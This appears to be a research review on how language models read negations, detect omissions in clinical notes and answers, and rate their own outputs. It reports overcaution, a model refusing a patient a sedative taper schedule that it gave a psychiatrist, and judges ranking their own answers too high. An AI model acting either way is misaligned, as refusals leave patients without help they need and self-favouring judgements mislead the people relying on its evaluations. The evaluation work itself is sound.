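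In a published case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, the model listed seven symptoms as denied, including cough, fever and weight loss. Only palpitations were denied in the case text. Sarcoidosis scored −0.024 and came last in the tool's ranking, even though the same model had named it as the most likely diagnosis. When a researcher removed the six false denials, the score rose to 0.073. The false denials may not explain the whole change, because a second score that ignores denied symptoms also changed.

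Systems differ even in the codes they use for the four states. CheXpert, a large collection of labelled chest X-rays, uses 0 for absent and −1 for uncertain (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, *NAST*, 2026). In Singh's tool, 0 means unrecorded and −1 means denied. A program that read CheXpert's labels using Singh's codes would treat every uncertain finding as denied.

### Plain negations in radiology reports

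Current models read ordinary negations well. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 1,200 reports by radiologists at three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The models had to delete every passage that ruled out a finding and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers checked which mentions of 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", remained, and compared the results with human labels. Two annotators who separately labelled 1,000 reports from the full collection agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.957).

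| Model | F1 | Negated sentences recognised | Negative shorthand recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 97.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 94.9% | 93.7% |

Gemma 4 missed nearly one in five shorthand entries such as "(–) Metastasis". The comparison may favour GPT-5.3 Chat, because the researchers refined their prompt on that model. They also trained much smaller models on 4,200 human-labelled reports, and these did slightly better than all three larger models, with F1 scores of up to 0.985.

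F1 doesn't show which kind of error is more common. The published figures imply that GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 of 1,160 negated mentions, which would cause false alarms in an alert system, and wrongly deleted about 44 mentions that weren't negated, which could suppress real alerts.

The study also used two classes instead of four states. Weng and colleagues counted an infarct that "cannot be excluded" as present, and a diagnosis that the radiologist couldn't assess, for example because the patient had moved, as negated. This makes sense for deciding when to send an alert, but it gives an unreadable scan the same label as a negative one. Only nine of the negative mentions in the test involved any speculation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle uncertainty.

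*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests finer distinctions with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given a statement and a radiologist's report, Jev classifies whether the report supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it. It chose the expected answer on 125 of 131 constructed examples. After reviewing the errors, the researchers corrected three of their own labels and simplified one statement, which raised the count to 129.

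On the revised set, Jev got all 22 direct negations and all 16 uncertain statements right. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small, and the researchers had revised the set after seeing Jev's answers. A model with a true accuracy of about 85% could still get all 22 negations right.

A larger test used 1,398 sentences from an existing dataset, each altered to say that a finding in the original report was absent. Jev flagged 91.9% of them. A sentence counted as flagged if Jev rated it as probably unsupported by the original report, so the test can't show whether Jev recognised a reversal or only a lack of support.

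### Double negatives and broad negatives

One of Jev's two remaining errors was on a double negative: "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion." The report described a left effusion, but Jev classified the statement as contradicting the report. Few radiologists would write such a sentence, so this error matters less than the second.

In that example, the statement was about a fractured femur, and the chest X-ray report contained "No acute osseous abnormality". The correct answer was "not addressed", because a chest X-ray doesn't show the femur. Jev answered "contradicted", applying a broad negative about the bones in the image to the whole skeleton. Broad negatives are common in real reports, and a model that reads them this way will record findings as absent when nobody checked for them.

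Older results on negative answers look much worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o to turn passages from clinical guidelines into questions with the answers "Yes", "No" and "No evidence". GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, answered 56.3% of all questions correctly but only 31.6% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". For example, one guideline stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy for chronic neck pain "provides no added benefit", but the model answered that dry needling helped.

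Wang and Chen blame the mistakes on double negatives and complicated wording. But the model was apparently given only the question, in which case it can't have misread the passage. A model without knowledge of the guideline and with a bias towards answering that treatments work would make the same mistakes. In a related test, GPT-5 was given the source abstracts for questions it had got wrong, and it then answered 79% of them correctly, so missing knowledge was probably a large part of the problem.

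GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. Its F1 was 0.80 for "Yes", 0.61 for "No" and 0.33 for "No evidence". GPT-5 also answered without the source text, so Weng and colleagues' results are a better guide to how well a current model reads a negation in text it is given.

The low score for "No evidence" points to another problem, that the phrase can mean two things. A radiologist who writes "no evidence of pneumothorax" has looked for one and is reporting that it is absent, but a reviewer who finds "no evidence" that a treatment works may mean only that nobody has done a good enough study. A model that tags both as "absent" will misclassify the reviewer's statement.

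### Models that read the image

A model that interprets X-rays can reverse a finding without misreading any report. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models which finding was present in a chest X-ray. Each of the 235 questions had three options: a finding that was present (such as "consolidation"), its negation ("no consolidation") and a different finding. The labels came from CheXpert. The negated option contradicts the image, but a careful reader could reject it without looking at the image, because "no consolidation" is the absence of a finding.

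| Model | Chose the negated option | Correct | Correct after a rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 65% | 31.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65% | 30.2% | 95.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 45% | 51.9% | 96.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11% | 56.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 62.6% | 73.2% |
| CheXagent | 3% | 37.9% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The share of negated choices is more informative than the accuracy. Fang and colleagues describe the third option as "another positive finding", which seems to mean it was also present in the image. If so, choosing it wasn't really a mistake.

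The two models with the highest rates did about the same on a much larger set of 135,754 questions, so the small sample doesn't explain the result. Asking them to reason step by step reduced MedGemma 4B's negated choices from 153 to 122 and Qwen's from 153 to 57.

The wording of the negated option also made a large difference, but not in the same direction for both models.

| Negated option | MedGemma 4B chose it | Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose it |
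|---|---|---|
| "No X" | 65% | 65% |
| "Absence of X" | 76% | 60% |
| "X is not present" | 53% | 80% |
| "No evidence of X" | 91% | 71% |
| "Clear of X" | 91% | 56% |

"No evidence of" is a standard phrase in radiology, so MedGemma's 91% is a bad sign for a medical model. A test that used only "No X" would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers also asked which finding was absent. Here the right answer was "edema", and "no edema" counted as an error. GPT-4o chose the negated option in 470 of 507 questions. "No edema" is a true description of the image, and a person might well give that answer, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The order of the options also mattered, as MedGemma 4B's errors of this kind fell from 351 to 256 when the researchers shuffled them.

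The rule-based check in the first table does not use the image. If a question asks which finding is present and the model has chosen the only negated option, the check replaces that option with the matching finding, so "no consolidation" becomes "consolidation". It removed every reversal in this test, but it was almost certain to, because the matching finding was always the right answer. In a patient without consolidation, the check would replace a true statement with an invented finding. The first version also missed all four other wordings until the researchers added them to its list.

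All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have far lower rates. The results still show that even a model built for medicine can have this problem.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. Their benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, has 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The options in one version of each question describe absent findings with a negation, such as "no cardiomegaly" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart), while the options in the other use a positive phrase, such as "normal heart size". The rest of the wording is almost the same.

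The models in this test are related to CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and they don't write text. All seven medical models did worse on the negated version. The gap for the original CLIP was 15.4 percentage points, and the researchers' own training method reduced it to 2.8.

A likely reason is that these models respond mainly to which words a caption contains. "Edema without cardiomegaly" and "cardiomegaly without edema" contain the same words, while the positive versions don't. The pairs aren't fully equivalent, though. "Sharp costophrenic angles", meaning clear corners where the lungs meet the chest wall, is used to mean no pleural effusion, but a small effusion can leave those corners clear.

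### Denials that the software loses

Even if a model reads a denial correctly, the software that processes its answer can reverse it. In Singh's tool, a program matches each symptom on the model's lists to a code in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Singh found 26 cases in which this step turned a denied symptom into evidence for a condition. For example, denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, denied pain became "pain insensitivity", a disorder in which people can't feel pain, and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance.

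Singh ran the tool on 750 cases but doesn't report how many denied symptoms they contained, so the error rate is unknown.

The program first looks for a literal match and then for the code with the closest meaning, using a model that measures the similarity of texts. Such measures tend to reflect the topic, so "denies pain" can score as very similar to "pain". Most of the codes also name abnormalities, so the software has to store a denial as the ordinary code plus a separate marker for absence. If any later step drops the marker, only the symptom is left. Tests of the language model won't reveal this error, because the model's answer was right. A developer has to compare the stored codes with the original text to find it.

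### Which absences look reliable

Developers can trust a strong current model to recognise "no pneumothorax" in a typical English radiology report, at least for sorting reports or suppressing false alerts. Some models also recognise shorthand reliably, but Gemma 4's results show that developers should test this separately.

There is much less evidence on negations that cover only part of a finding. In "Tibial shaft fractures without displacement", an example from Weng and colleagues, the fracture is present and only the displacement is absent. A model that applies "without" to the whole phrase would wrongly treat the fracture as absent. Their published results don't show how often this error occurs. Their test set also contained no alert words negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral".

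Uncertain findings need larger tests. Of the four states, models look least reliable on findings that the author never mentioned. Qwen3.5-9B invented denials of such symptoms, and Jev made a similar error with the femur. Developers can make these errors easier to catch by requiring the model to quote the sentence that supports each "absent" tag, because an unmentioned finding has no such sentence. The quotes won't reveal real findings that the model left out of its list.

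## Can models notice what a clinical text leaves out?

A model can tag only the findings it has written down. If a radiologist's report mentions a lung nodule and the model leaves it off its list of findings, the nodule gets no urgency or severity tag, so the tags can't show that it is missing. Finding the omission requires comparing the list with the report, and developers often use a judge for this.

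Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes (software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations) in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Their own study, from August 2026, tests whether judges notice omissions. The lead author works for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the two methods it favours. The team has published its prompts and nearly all of the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

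### Removing one fact from a note

Testing a judge on omissions requires notes with a known gap. Notes written by clinicians can't provide the answer key, because they have gaps of their own. When a model compared 98 such notes with the transcripts of the consultations, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The researchers therefore started from the transcripts, and made most of their omission pairs (185 of 293) in five steps:

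1. A model listed the facts in each transcript, and three further model calls checked the list. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the model found 646 of the 650 facts on the authors' own lists.
2. Models corrected the original note to match the transcript. The result is the intact note.
3. One model marked every place where the note stated a given fact, and a model from a different family checked the marks.
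4. A program deleted one or all of those statements, and a model sometimes tidied the sentence left behind.
5. Two models from different families checked that the right statements were gone, that no other fact had gone with them, and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace passed the final check. The benchmark therefore includes partial removals. Of the 293 omissions, 150 leave no trace of the fact, 86 leave a fragment, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the assessment still refers to it.

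The full set has 500 pairs of notes, each an intact note and a copy with one error. The main test used 495 of them, the 293 with an omission and the 202 with a commission. All the consultations were acted, simulated or invented. Models did most of the building and checking of the set. No outside clinician has confirmed that the missing facts belonged in the notes, and a good clinician might have left some of them out.

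### Eight judges

The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same model from the GPT family. Half the prompts covered only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and the other half also covered whether the note left out anything important. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, and the researchers averaged the eight answers.

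The two "intact note preferred" columns below show how often each judge scored the intact note above the flawed one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show the share of notes each judge flagged when given only one note.

| Prompt covers | Answer | Calls | Intact note preferred, commissions | Intact note preferred, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
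|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
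| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges preferred the intact note in 0.79 to 0.94 of the commission pairs but only 0.50 to 0.63 of the omission pairs. The low omission scores in the top four rows aren't surprising, because those prompts covered only unsupported statements and deleting a fact doesn't create one. The bottom four rows are fairer evidence because those judges had instructions to look for missing information, and they still did little better than chance.

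A clinic has no intact copy to compare a note with, so the last two columns matter more. The yes/no judges whose prompts mentioned completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the intact ones. The scoring judges flagged very few notes of either kind.

The best judge did better when no trace of the fact remained (0.69) than when a full restatement survived (0.53). A judge is arguably right to pass a note that still states the fact somewhere, but even 0.69 is far below the same judge's 0.94 on commissions.

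Fox and colleagues also ran two of the eight prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose the intact note in 95% and 96% of commission pairs, but in only 55% and 68% of omission pairs, so the gap between commissions and omissions isn't specific to one model. Gemini did much better than the GPT judge on single notes. With the one-call scoring prompt, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of intact notes, while the GPT judge flagged about 5% of each. The GPT judge ran with its reasoning switched off, which Gemini's interface doesn't allow. The worst results in the table may therefore reflect the settings as much as they reflect judges in general.

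### Why omissions are harder to spot

A judge can check an invented dose in a note against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. Fox and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work outside medicine.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. In another test, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into poems and code instead. Three models found nearly all the insertions in the poems (about 99.5%) and most of those in the code (at least 86.2%). Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions.

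The proposed cause is the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind these models. As the model processes each token, it compares that token with "keys" for the earlier tokens, which work a little like index entries, and draws information from the ones that match. An inserted line has keys in the edited copy but a deleted line does not, so the model can find a deletion only by checking whether each line of the original has a match in the copy.

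When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where to look. Attention also can't fully explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0% on number sequences and 40.0% on code, even though a deleted line leaves no key in either. The models tested were from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

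The explanation is still useful because it leads to a prediction. If judges need something concrete to look for, rewording a question about missing information should help very little, but naming the fact that might be missing should help a lot.

### What didn't help

The three attempted remedies in the table above were adding completeness to the prompt, using scores and making eight calls. Each improved the omission results by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average, but none produced a judge that could usefully flag individual notes.

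The researchers also tried rewording the prompt of the judge that Composo uses in its own product. The original prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement didn't help, and the share of omissions flagged went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of intact notes with all three wordings, so the instruction improved detection without changing the false-alarm rate.

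Next they used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt after reading about the judge's mistakes. The new prompt for the best of the eight judges did well enough on the consultations used to select it, but gained only 0.004 on 47 unseen consultations. Without the second test, a developer would have overestimated the improvement.

On the omission pairs from those 47 consultations, more reasoning raised the one-call scoring judge's result from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved the results on commissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

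### Checking one fact at a time

Two methods worked better. Both replace the open-ended question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrow questions, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note. Another removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

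The other is a prompt that GEPA wrote during an early search. It tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one in a single call. The prompt was no use until the researchers let the model reason, presumably because the model previously had no room to carry out the instructions. They flag a note if it scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Pipeline | GEPA prompt |
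|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | the missing fact and its severity | a score below 10 |

The GEPA prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and its flags are much easier to act on because each names a missing fact. A clinician can check one named fact in seconds but would have to reread the whole note to interpret a score of 9.

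The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers added the pipeline's list to the ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the judge improved from 0.57 to 0.63 on omission pairs. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

How the software combines those verdicts also matters. Flagging a note when any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught only 7.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and wrongly flagged 2.1% of intact notes. The second method caught fewer omissions because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the share. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. A developer who averages a model's ratings of individual findings into one quality score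 could lose the most important information in the same way.

The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline also lists facts from transcripts, using the same model. It might therefore be good at this benchmark but not at finding omissions in general. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-by-fact method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician, who didn't know which method had given which verdict, agreed with the pipeline every time. This is reassuring, but the physician was the lead author, and ten notes is a small sample.

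The same physician agreed less with the pipeline's severity grades. In a blind review of ten facts that had triggered flags, the physician graded only one as critical, and six after a second look with more context. All ten mattered clinically, but the label "critical" overstated their severity.

The pipeline is also bad at finding commissions. When it scored notes by the share of facts covered, it ranked the intact note higher in only 0.66 of commission pairs, because inventing a finding doesn't remove a real one. The GEPA prompt doesn't have this weakness (0.98). A developer who uses the pipeline needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

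In both methods the judge rated notes it hadn't written, so neither is a self-rating. If one model writes a note and then lists the facts to check it against, it may miss the same fact both times. Having a different model make the list seems a sensible precaution, though the study didn't test it.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 10% of them have an omission. The rates above, along with those of the eight-call yes/no judge whose prompt covered completeness, would give these results:

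| | Pipeline | GEPA prompt | Yes/no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 25 | 37 | 42 |
| False flags | 24 | 56 | 289 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 40% | 13% |
| Omissions missed | 75 | 63 | 58 |

About half of the pipeline's flags and 40% of the GEPA prompt's would be correct, which is enough to justify a clinician's time. The absence of a flag means much less, because a note the pipeline doesn't flag still has about an 8% chance of containing an omission, compared with 10% before the check. Telling clinic staff they could skim unflagged notes would probably do more harm than good.

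The shares of correct flags are also uncertain, because the pipeline's false-alarm rate is based on just 3 flags on 112 intact notes. The rate's 95% confidence interval is 0.9% to 7.6%, so the share of correct flags could be from about a quarter to three quarters.

The rates changed a great deal when the researchers ran both methods on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and no error of any kind in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The GEPA prompt, in a single run, flagged 85.1% and 44.2%.

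Some of those extra false alarms are probably genuine omissions that the panel missed or considered too minor to count. Real notes leave out more than the constructed ones, and the pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. With its threshold lowered from 10 to 8, the GEPA prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. Any clinic using the prompt would have to set the threshold on its own notes. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had an omission, and in 34 of them it seemed to identify the right one, because it named a fact that matched one the panel had verified. However, a program judged those matches by shared wording.

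### How well do clinicians do?

A method that catches a quarter or a third of omissions may not do much worse than physicians. Fox and colleagues took their results for physicians from other studies. In one, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

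Clinicians did better when they had the source document beside them, finding 50.4% of omissions in a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026). Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues (2026) caught between 42% and 92% of omissions in radiology reports, but their task was easier because the omissions were missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone.

The tasks are too different to say whether the two methods match a physician. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed many omissions, but they missed factual errors just as often, whereas the judges were much worse at catching omissions than factual errors. If this difference holds up elsewhere, a model and a clinician reviewing the same note will tend to miss different things, and a clinic shouldn't assume that one can replace the other.

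### Answers to patients' questions

Completeness is harder to define and judge for an answer to a patient's question than for a note based on a transcript. The transcript limits what the note could be missing, but there is always something more that a doctor might have mentioned in an answer.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models as judges (Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 mini) on two sets of answers. The first set had 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, written by five older models. Clinicians had marked the omissions in these answers and how harmful each could be. The second set had 1,281 answers from OpenAI's HealthBench. Clinicians had written the criteria that a good answer should meet, and GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them.

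The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

Adding graded examples and instructions to search for gaps made the judges flag many more answers. Llama caught 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers with a simple three-grade scale and 47% with these additions. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that the examples lowered the threshold for flagging an answer without helping the judges tell good answers from bad. GPT-5 mini's AUC on the same test fell from 0.64 to 0.58, which fits that conclusion, but Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63, which doesn't. Even so, no combination of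 judge and prompt exceeded an AUC of 0.66.

The examples also changed the kind of mistake the judges made. With the three-grade scale and no examples, the judge showed no awareness of the gap the clinician had identified in 77% of the missed cases. With examples, this fell to 50%, but the share in which the judge mentioned the gap and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points, so poor judgements of severity cancelled much of the improvement in noticing omissions.

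Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often cited different omissions. GPT-5 mini compared their explanations and found the same main concern in 24.6% of cases, a partial overlap in 45.2% and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician pointed out that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge cited the lack of advice on when to stop and seek care, and of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) that can make exercise unsafe.

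DeLucia and colleagues treat such cases as failures by the judge, but the judge's criticism seems at least as serious as the clinician's. A second clinician might also have listed different omissions, and the study doesn't report how often clinicians agreed. The finding is still a problem for any system that uses a judge's explanation to rewrite an answer, because the rewrite could fail to address the clinician's concern.

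### When the rubric lets omissions pass

A judge can also miss an omission because its rubric doesn't count it as one. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios designed to set caution against a patient's needs. In one, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five of its graded answers, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the question, it provided a schedule every time.

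Two models graded the responses for omission harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a general rubric. The structured evaluator, again Claude Opus 4.6, first went through a checklist of actions that a physician considered critical for that scenario and marked each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Both graded the same text for 767 responses. The evaluator found some omission harm in 551 of them, and the primary judge found none in 477 of those 551 (86.6%). Agreement between the two was essentially at chance level (kappa = 0.014).

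Gemini seems to have been a reasonable judge, since it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Two physicians graded 100 responses using Gemini's rubric. The weighted kappa was 0.58 between the two physicians, 0.57 between Gemini and one of them, and 0.75 between Gemini and the other.

Gringras therefore blames the rubric, which limits the score to 1 if the response offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward given their stated constraints". A refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department meets this condition, as long as the patient hasn't ruled that out. Gemini gave 0 to all five of Claude's refusals in the alprazolam case. When Claude refused again in a later run, Gemini and both physicians also gave that response 0. A better judge using this rubric would presumably give the same scores.

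This explains the alprazolam case well but not the whole disagreement, because a limit of 1 doesn't force a judge to give 0. The choice of model also mattered, even with the same rubric. Using Gemini's rubric on a sample of responses, Claude Opus scored omission harm 0.50 points higher than Gemini on average, and GPT-5.2 scored it 0.31 points higher. The structured evaluator's scores were 0.91 points higher than Gemini's. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a large part of the disagreement came from using Claude rather than from the checklist.

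Claude graded its own responses as well as the other models', which makes this one of the few real tests of self-rating. It didn't excuse all its own omissions, since it gave its refusals in the alprazolam case a 2, where Gemini gave them a 0. But Claude graded all the models more harshly than Gemini did, so this doesn't show that it was as hard on itself as on the others. In scenarios with both a patient's and a doctor's version, Claude graded its own answers 0.65 points worse in the patient's version, while Gemini's grades for the same answers differed by only 0.06.

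It isn't clear which grader was closer to the truth. Gringras planned to compare the structured evaluator with physicians but didn't, and only seven responses were graded by all of them. On those seven, the evaluator's average was 1.43, Gemini's was 0.29, and the physicians' were 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used the rubric that Gringras considers faulty, so their low scores aren't proof that the evaluator was wrong. To settle the question, physicians would have to grade the responses against the checklist and agree on what belongs on it. One physician wrote all the reference answers, and some doctors would defend the decision not to give a patient a schedule without supervision.

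## Do models rate their own outputs more favourably than others do?

A model may give its own answer top marks because it is biased, because the answer is good, or because it gives every answer top marks. Self-preference is the part of the rating that remains after accounting for the answer's quality and the judge's general leniency. Studies measure it in different ways, and several don't fully separate it from quality or leniency.

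### Eight models rank one another's answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then judged the answers. For each question, a judge saw the eight answers in random order without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It then ranked the answers from best to worst with no ties, and the ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

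The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank an answer gets from its own model with the ranks it gets from the other judges:

ARB = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ r_k − r_own

Here J is the number of judges, r_k is the rank from outside judge k, the sum runs over the seven outside judges, and r_own is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the outside judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 4.2 − 3 = +1.2 places. Every judge ranks the same answer against the same competitors, so writing well does not alone raise a model's measured bias.

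All eight models favoured their own answers. The pooled bias was +1.22 places (95% CI 1.18 to 1.26), and the biases of individual models ranged from +0.32 to +2.94. The study also reports a score bias (the model's own score for its answer minus the outside judges' average score) and a win rate (the share of competing answers that a model ranked below its own). The table's two rank columns are derived from the published win rates and biases.

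| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from outside judges | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
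| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures give conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This is probably because Terra scores all answers strictly. Its answers averaged about 4.4 out of 5 from outside judges and 3.7 from Terra itself, but if Terra gave most other answers about 3, its own would still rank higher. A raw score difference therefore reflects how a judge uses the scale as much as whom it favours.

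The win rate has a different weakness, because it also rises when a model's answers are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the others, but the outside judges also tended to put them first or second. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of the others, which makes it seem to underrate them, but it still placed them slightly higher than any other judge did.

Rank bias avoids both problems but has a ceiling. Outside judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could show a bias of at most about 1.0, and it showed 0.97. They ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at 4.7 on average, so that model had far more room to rank its own answers higher. Ansari and colleagues cite Opus's middling bias as a sign that self-preference doesn't depend on answer quality. The ceiling makes that argument weak, and it also means the table doesn't reliably rank the models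 by bias.

### Hiding the names, dropping the rubric

The researchers changed the judging conditions to see what the bias depended on. When they removed the rubric for a sample of 100 questions, the pooled bias was +1.26, so the judges weren't simply rewarding answers written to suit the five criteria. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge whose bias was no longer distinguishable from zero. The rankings with and without the rubric agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers.

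Hiding which model wrote each answer does almost nothing to prevent self-preference. When the researchers labelled every answer to 200 questions with its model's name, the bias fell only slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15.

The bias did not clearly differ by medical specialty either. It was positive in every specialty, from +0.91 places in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and variation of that size could easily be chance.

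In conversations, the effect was about half as large. Each model played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with Mistral Small as the patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The pooled bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear trend by length. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, but at every length Qwen ranked them higher than the outside judges did.

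Most of the drop from single answers to conversations came from the two GPT models, with Sol falling from +2.94 to an average of +0.89. This may be because a long written answer has more room for a recognisable layout and referencing style than a few turns of dialogue, but the study didn't test this.

### Who was right?

Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet tell which rankings are correct. If GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers three places higher than the other models on the panel do, it may be biased towards them, or its rankings may reflect a quality that physicians also value and the other models' rankings miss.

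However, the models can't all be right about themselves. Any true ranking of eight answers has an average rank of 4.5, but the ranks that the eight models gave their own answers average about 3.4. As a group, the models therefore placed their own answers about one position too high, whatever the physicians eventually decide. The physicians' judgements are still needed to show which models overrated themselves.

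### Two studies with human ratings

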